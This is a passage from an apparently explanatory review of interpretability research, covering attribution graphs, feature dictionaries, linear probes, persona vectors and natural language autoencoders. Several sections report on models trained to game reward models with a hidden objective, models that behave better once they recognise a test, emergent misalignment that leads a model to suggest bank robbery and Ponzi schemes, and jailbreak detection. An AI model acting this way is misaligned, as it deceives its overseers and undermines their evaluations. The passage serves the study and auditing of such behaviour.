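Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", an induction head would supply "Sally". Haiku's attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model repeated it. It omits how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first, which is the interesting part of induction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this may be a step backwards from earlier methods. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, lists a July 2025 method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds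 them to the graphs.

Error nodes can also hide almost all of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware, it refused, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

A graph may also be short because it is wrong, which is more worrying. A feature that writes to many layers can skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps that gives the same answers, and the usual penalty on active features can encourage this. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models.

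Ameisen and colleagues measured how faithful the graphs were to their 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. They also made the same change to the model and to its corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the similarity fell over the following layers. Graphs therefore seem fairly reliable about nearby connections and less so about long chains, which readers most want explained.

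### Why one graph doesn't give a rule

The Dallas graph uses the attention patterns and error nodes from one prompt, so it doesn't establish that Haiku finds every state capital in two steps. A slightly different prompt may activate different features even if the mechanism is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active in only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features.

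The same problem makes it hard to tell how widely a mechanism applies. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that the languages seemed to share, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Someone comparing only the graphs would underestimate how much of the mechanism the languages share.

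Reading the connections from the weights would avoid this, because weights are the same for every prompt. Researchers hope eventually to read a network this way, much as a programmer reads code. A virtual weight is the direct connection between two features, and it measures how much the direction one feature writes overlaps with the direction the other reads.

Superposition makes these weights misleading. Because unrelated features overlap, two of them can have a large virtual weight between them without ever being active together. Researchers call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these weights.

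Connections between features are easier to interpret within a narrow subject. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most of the connections among the 2,931 features most relevant to two-digit addition in their small model. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5. But when they listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games across all subjects, many had no clear relation to games.

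### Interference in a very small model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured the problem in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP, then wrote out every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

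They gave each weight up to two scores. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the probabilities the model outputs. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, since the model predicts better without it. Computing helpfulness takes a lot of compute, so they measured it only for samples of the weights.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other connections usually outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second.

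Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights from the whole model. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

This is real progress in identifying interference, but it still leaves far too many weights to read. The larger cut leaves 15% of them, about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. At ten seconds per weight, one person would need more than 60 working years to read them. A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't solve this, since nearly half of the weights sampled were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would still require about 8 million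 weights, and Turner and colleagues warn that removing many weights at once may have effects that this estimate misses.

They suspect that the model has a simpler description in other units. For example, a few rules about parts of speech might replace thousands of connections between individual tokens. Their transcoder was also imperfect, and some of its features mixed several meanings. A short description may therefore still exist, but the result shows that removing interference from today's features isn't enough to find one, even in a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot.

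### Making graphs shorter

Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping in 2025 and found that no method covered all the groupings they needed. Later researchers have had more success on simple tasks. Birardi and Paulo run each feature on a few related prompts and group features that respond in similar ways. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's own neurons by which input tokens activate them and which output tokens they promote, then uses language models to write the labels. *DifFRACT* (2026) shrinks graphs by merging copies of the same feature at different positions, in an image-generating model whose graphs have about 10,000 nodes.

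In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use the simplest approach, which is to show a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to sort them into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, similar to the Dallas one, the sorted graph included a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely.

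The automatic groups compare well with those made by hand, though the comparisons are narrow. Birardi and Paulo tried to change Gemma's answer from each of the 49 other state capitals to Austin. They succeeded 40 times with automatic groups, 38 times with hand-made groups for Texas, and never with random features. They counted the best of several settings for each state, and the method was much less reliable elsewhere, succeeding only 19% of the time on questions about painters. Arora and colleagues' labels predicted neurons' effects on the output better than human labels did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65) and predicted the neurons' inputs about equally well. But their method keeps whichever candidate label scores best on this test, which gives it an advantage.

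Patel and colleagues also found that their labels were too coarse to describe how a model does arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers already know what the labels should be. People make similar mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the passages they had looked at fitted both labels.

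Because grouping takes little effort, researchers can also search many graphs for a few worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten, two of which were interesting. They had to read only 1% of the graphs, but nobody knows what the other 990 contained.

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the model simpler. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* describes models trained so that only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which leaves each neuron with few connections to trace. Their circuits are easier to understand, but the models are less capable for their size. Turner and colleagues report that a replication by Drori produced small, interpretable circuits that could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Sparse models also still need a catalogue. Neuronpedia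 has automatically labelled every MLP neuron and residual-stream channel in one of them, and other researchers have built a reference work for its individual weights.

### Short claims that came out of the graphs

The best-known finding from attribution graphs is that a language model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to choose the word at the last moment. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

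The sentence "Haiku plans its rhymes" is still too general, because features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. One of the two interesting Wikipedia graphs may show similar planning in Gemma 2 2B. In a sentence about a highway that begins to follow "the North", features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues didn't report an intervention on this example, so the evidence is weaker than for Haiku.

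Other graphs of Haiku have also led to claims that fit in a sentence:

- Haiku adds two-digit numbers by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit separately, then combining the two. Asked how it did so, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.
- Haiku treats questions as unanswerable by default, and features for familiar names suppress this response. It can therefore invent an answer when it recognises a name but knows little about the person.
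- The same features handle the meaning of a simple question in several languages, while separate ones select the language of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that these mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and they say the sample is biased towards what their tools can detect. Each claim also leaves out most of the attribution graph it is based on. They say their most consistent finding is that even simple responses involve complex mechanisms, which only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe faithfully.

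The claims are still much easier to reuse than the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it. A researcher who wants to know whether another model plans its rhymes can look for the planned word in its activations at the line break, without building a graph.

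## Controlled comparisons of dictionaries with simpler methods

Feature dictionaries take a lot of resources to train and label, so developers need to know whether dictionaries can do anything that simpler methods can't. Since early 2025, several groups have tested this by comparing dictionaries with simpler methods on the same task. The simpler method is usually a linear probe, a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples so that an activation's score along it indicates whether a concept is present.

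### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on prompts from users who want help with something harmful. Many included a jailbreak, text designed to trick a model into complying. The team expected dictionaries to do well because a probe limited to a few meaningful dictionary entries should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

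They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

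The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used one dictionary entry couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 entries, they fitted those prompts well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

One reason is that the dictionary loses relevant information. The team fitted a linear probe to the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This probe scored less than 0.001 below the ordinary probe on the training prompts but 0.048 below it on the unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

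Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't test how well dictionaries describe activations, because even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe to generalise. Smith and colleagues suggest this could be because harmful intent isn't a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap counts against dictionaries whatever its cause. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence about which tool to use as a filter, but much weaker evidence about whether a dictionary's entries are real. The result was one of several that led the team to give SAE research lower priority.

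*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, reports a similar result from a broader comparison. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers also made the tasks harder by providing few examples, mislabelling some of them, or making one answer much rarer than the other. Dictionaries did best on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. This test favoured dictionaries, because they would have improved the results even by helping only occasionally. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

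The best result for dictionaries on this kind of task came from Anthropic. Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic's dictionaries had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when the classifier could use each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach didn't consistently beat ordinary probes that also read the whole prompt.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

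Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested concept detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, so each concept supposedly had its own dictionary entry. For each concept, they collected 72 responses that contained it and 72 that didn't, and fitted the simpler methods to these examples. The detection test included difficult cases, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

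In the steering test, the model had to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model graded the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency from 0 to 2, and the researchers combined the grades:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. Any grade of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

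| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Dictionary entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
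| Dictionary entry, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The dictionaries failed at detection mostly because their entries were poorly labelled. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose an entry, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries contained much better entries than the labels suggested. But counting words worked almost as well, so a high score on this task evidently doesn't require much insight into the model.

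Choosing a dictionary entry that detected a concept better didn't improve steering. Detection and steering performance differed even more for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the dictionaries. A difference of means steered better than a dictionary entry in only 59% of comparisons. ReFT-r1 did so in 82%, which shows that a single direction can steer fairly well when trained to do so. The large effect of the refusal direction therefore isn't typical of a difference of means for an arbitrary concept.

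Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, particularly on the larger model. This is unsurprising, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. We learn nothing about the model's internals from a prompt, but prompting is the obvious choice for someone who only wants the model to mention baseball.

### Choosing entries that steer

In May 2026, Anthropic compared two transcoder features that both respond to "green" and make the model more likely to output it. When researchers asked for the colour of grass and suppressed one of the features, the model answered "Red". Suppressing the other did not affect the answer to that question, but it changed the answer when they asked for green's hex code, the number that represents the colour on a web page.

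The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Always ranking the right feature first would score 0, and guessing would score about 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it was given only the passages on which each feature was most active. It scored 0.355 when it was also given the outputs and later features that each feature promoted. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result helps explain why labels based on such passages are a poor guide to steering.

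In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give dictionaries a fairer test by replacing the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each dictionary entry, they calculated the share of each post's tokens on which the entry was active, and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and entries with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best-matched pairs of entry and tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

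On several forums, these entries steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on the same model. Prompting was still better. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answer included the concept, steering did nearly as well as prompting, so most of prompting's advantage probably comes from the damage steering does to the rest of the answer. They describe steering with features as controlled damage, which makes it less suitable for a commercial product than for research.

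The reply shows that AxBench underestimated what the best entries can do, but its comparison with LoRA is biased towards dictionaries. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have too. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that the dictionary already matched well, which a developer who needs to control a particular behaviour can't do.

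*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar drawback on a safety task. Strengthening dictionary entries related to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

### Measuring progress between dictionaries

Even if current dictionaries lose to simpler methods, better ones might not, but researchers would need a reliable way to recognise them. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures, including label quality, absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge. They acknowledge that simpler methods beat dictionaries on several tasks. Dictionaries clearly beat one weak baseline, which detects concepts from a few individual numbers in the residual stream. A dictionary entry is thus a better detector than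 a single number in the activation, though usually a worse one than a direction fitted to the whole activation.

When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, reconstructions and labels generally improved. But most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate, probably because of feature splitting. Matryoshka dictionaries were the main exception.

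Some of these results are now in doubt. Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommended dropping two. One of these two starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender because, for instance, all the doctors in its training data were male. The test then removes the dictionary entries most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier stops confusing the two. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 entries at a time, scores on both tests fell as the dictionaries were trained further.

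Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka dictionaries, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of concept detection was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. The benchmark can therefore reveal large differences between designs, but researchers could easily mistake noise for the small improvements they usually report. This adds to the doubts Korznikov and colleagues raised with their partly random dictionaries.

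### Searching for a hidden objective

These benchmarks start with a concept, but an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to earn high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, by exploiting their errors. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed; it could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data.

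The audit shows that SAEs can help people find a problem nobody has described to them, but not that SAEs were necessary, because there were only four teams and they differed in members, methods and access. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in the audit, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. The result might differ for an open model whose developer hasn't released the training data, because semantic search needs that data.

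### Fewer features for each turn

People who audit a model by reading its conversations also have many feature activations to interpret. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 activations. The turn-averaged autoencoders that Anthropic described in June 2026 would reduce this to 50, because they are trained to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn (a single message from the user or the assistant). Reading the labels for those 50 activations would take four minutes instead of the 33 hours estimated earlier.

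The researchers trained both kinds of dictionary on one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The most active features in the ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic. In the turn-averaged dictionary, they were about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

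Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of feature on a larger set of turns. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones (chance is 10%). But in 77% of comparisons, it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn. The ordinary features often included particular words from the text, which help identify a turn without explaining what happened in it. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from losing details that an auditor wouldn't need.

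Averaging may also hide brief events, such as a single deceptive step in a long answer, because a feature active on one token in 500 contributes only a five-hundredth of its strength to the average. A judge's preference also doesn't establish that an auditor would learn more from the features than from a plain summary of the conversation.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this mixed record. They argue that dictionaries are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. Researchers choose the concept in advance for detection and steering, but in discovery they have to find out which concept matters. That concept can be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

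Errors also matter less for discovery than for detection. A dictionary entry for surprise that misses half of all surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest that surprise affects how many people click on a headline. Researchers could then check this by labelling the headlines for surprise without using the dictionary.

The best evidence for the argument comes from a controlled comparison. Movva and colleagues trained a dictionary on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, and selected the entries that best predicted an outcome such as clicks on headlines. According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods such as topic modelling and prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. This is an improvement over simpler methods, but the findings are about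 headlines and their readers, not about how a language model works. Peng and colleagues' main example from inside a model, the discovery that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, didn't involve a comparison with a simpler method.

Where researchers have made such comparisons, the advantage in discovery looks smaller. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best dictionary entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so they corrected the data. This improved the test for every method, including the linear probe, which ultimately performed best. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by reading the texts that scored highest on a linear probe. Together with the success of semantic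 search in the audit, this suggests that dictionaries are useful for discovery but often replaceable. Dictionaries may also look better at discovery partly because researchers have compared them with fewer strong alternatives there.

Peng and colleagues' distinction also leaves out concepts that people can name but can't isolate in data. A difference of means requires examples that separate the concept from everything else. If every doctor in a dataset is male and every nurse is female, a direction for gender will also capture profession. Someone with a dictionary can instead read the entries' labels and remove those about gender. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from problems like this, and only about 35% from finding problems nobody anticipated. The task in the best-known demonstration turned out to be easier than expected, because deleting gendered words also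 worked well. Another researcher questioned whether the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Peng and colleagues have softened their position. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title that included the words "not to act on known concepts". They dropped those words in the 2026 conference version and accept that dictionaries may become competitive for acting on known concepts too. The distinction between discovering concepts and acting on known ones is more reliable as advice about the order of work than as a limit on what dictionaries can do. Researchers can search a dictionary for a concept they hadn't considered, collect labelled examples of it, and fit a single direction to test or monitor it. They then no longer need the dictionary for that concept, and the result is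 short enough for other people to check.

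## How laboratories use these results on their own models

In 2025, OpenAI followed the first part of this route to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Its researchers started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and narrowed it down to one. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o to write insecure code, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

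### From 2.1 million features to one

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and used it to compare the model before and after the harmful training:

1. They gave both versions 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and calculated how much more active each feature had become.
2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each of them.
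3. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering against these features made the misaligned versions behave better.
4. They worked out what the ten features meant from the passages on which each was most active, partly by reading them and partly with labels from another model.

The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest increase in activity, and another of the ten ranked 573rd, so the researchers needed the steering experiments to pick them out.

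The features suggest an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including some who would give bad advice. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to fit the new training examples, but this also strengthens the character's other habits. An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some support to this idea, since reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

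The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, and it rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared on that test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Misalignment could also be repaired without using the feature, as 35 short training steps on secure code reduced it to 0.1%.

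Like the sentence about refusal, the claim that one persona feature controls emergent misalignment is too simple. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours found in any of the misaligned models.

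Wang and colleagues may not have needed a feature catalogue. Soligo and colleagues, working at about the same time, found a direction with similar effects by comparing average activations on aligned and misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with a sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods, but this is an impression they did not measure. The autoencoder's clearest contribution was the idea of a persona, because a difference between average activations has no label to suggest one.

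Wang and colleagues also call this a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When they ranked features by their activity on the training examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but they would have needed another way to tell which of the 100 mattered.

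Later research supports the main result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionary features before and after harmful training in four open models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception strengthened, while features for safety and the assistant's identity weakened. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any harmful training, which fits the idea that the training strengthens something already present.

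In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm. Using a feature dictionary, they found that features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work presented at a lab meeting.

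Laboratories choose which of these investigations to publish, so outsiders don't know how many searches found nothing useful. The published cases can show that a catalogue sometimes leads to a compact finding, but not how often. The replication by Vetter and colleagues is therefore particularly valuable, since they work at a university and used models that other researchers can download.

### Directions found without a catalogue

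Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can often find its direction without searching a feature catalogue. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Persona vectors* describes an automated method that finds the direction for a character trait from only a definition of the trait. The main experiments cover evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and others cover traits such as politeness and humour. Steering with a trait's vector makes the model show the trait, and developers can monitor the same direction to detect personality changes during use.

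Researchers can test a vector for a trait only if someone has thought of that trait. A researcher investigating the car-advice model might have tried a vector for evil, but would have been much less likely to try one for sarcasm in fan fiction. Researchers can find such a trait by searching a catalogue, without thinking of it first, though this advantage disappears once someone has published the idea.

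Developers already worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

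The rate at which Sonnet would misbehave in ordinary use may differ from 8%. Nanda and colleagues call the correction partial and warn that it is hard to distinguish the effect of removing evaluation awareness from other side effects of steering. But the experiment showed that the original 0% score was misleading, and it didn't require a detailed understanding of the model.

### Turning an activation into text

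A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder, but it describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of active dictionary entries, so nobody has to compile or label a list of features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training repeats three steps:

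1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and the researchers measure the squared error.
3. The verbaliser learns to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them.

They score the result by the share of variation it explains:

share explained = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation

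If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the reconstructions explain 0.7 of the variance. The NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They ask Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This makes the descriptions readable from the start, but the verbaliser begins by imitating one model's guesses about another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

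A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Compressing a description to two or three sentences reduced accuracy much more, because the short version leaves out much of what the longer one conveys about the activation.

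### What the descriptions have been good for

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one example, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in its original language, and they later found such examples. The useful result was this one-sentence diagnosis, which they could confirm without the NLA.

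They also revisited, in Opus 4.6, the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the description of Opus's activations mentioned "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse instead, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered Opus along the difference. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "mouse" and "house". The short claim from the earlier attribution graphs was enough for them to know where to look in a newer model.

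For a harder test, the researchers returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models, this time with an AI agent as the auditor. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder produced features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

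This is a real advantage, but the comparison favoured the NLA because its verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had the relevant knowledge in its weights, while the dictionary was trained on general text. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the underlying motive. When agents could search the original training text, which included documents about the errors, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

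Anthropic also used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into words. The NLA's descriptions indicated it in 16% of runs on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. They indicated it in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by sampling 50 tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if even one description indicated awareness. Under this rule, even a grader that wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000, independently each time, would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors don't explain the results. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic also lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged, as one would expect.

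The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

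### Errors and costs

NLAs often invent details. Given text about Korean historical records, for example, one named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about particulars, and claims that recurred on several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about a model's reasoning, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues try to confirm important findings with other methods, including attribution graphs and training data.

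Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about an activation, have a related weakness. A question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" suggests a plausible answer, so the oracle may guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA receives no such hint, so its unexpected statements are more persuasive.

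NLAs also require a lot of computing and reading time. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 36 hours on 16 high-end chips, after the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens, or perhaps 375 words, and takes a person a minute and a half to read. Reading one for every token of a 500-token answer would take over 12 hours, which is less than the 33 hours needed to read dictionary labels, but still far too long for routine use. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

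### The Jacobian lens

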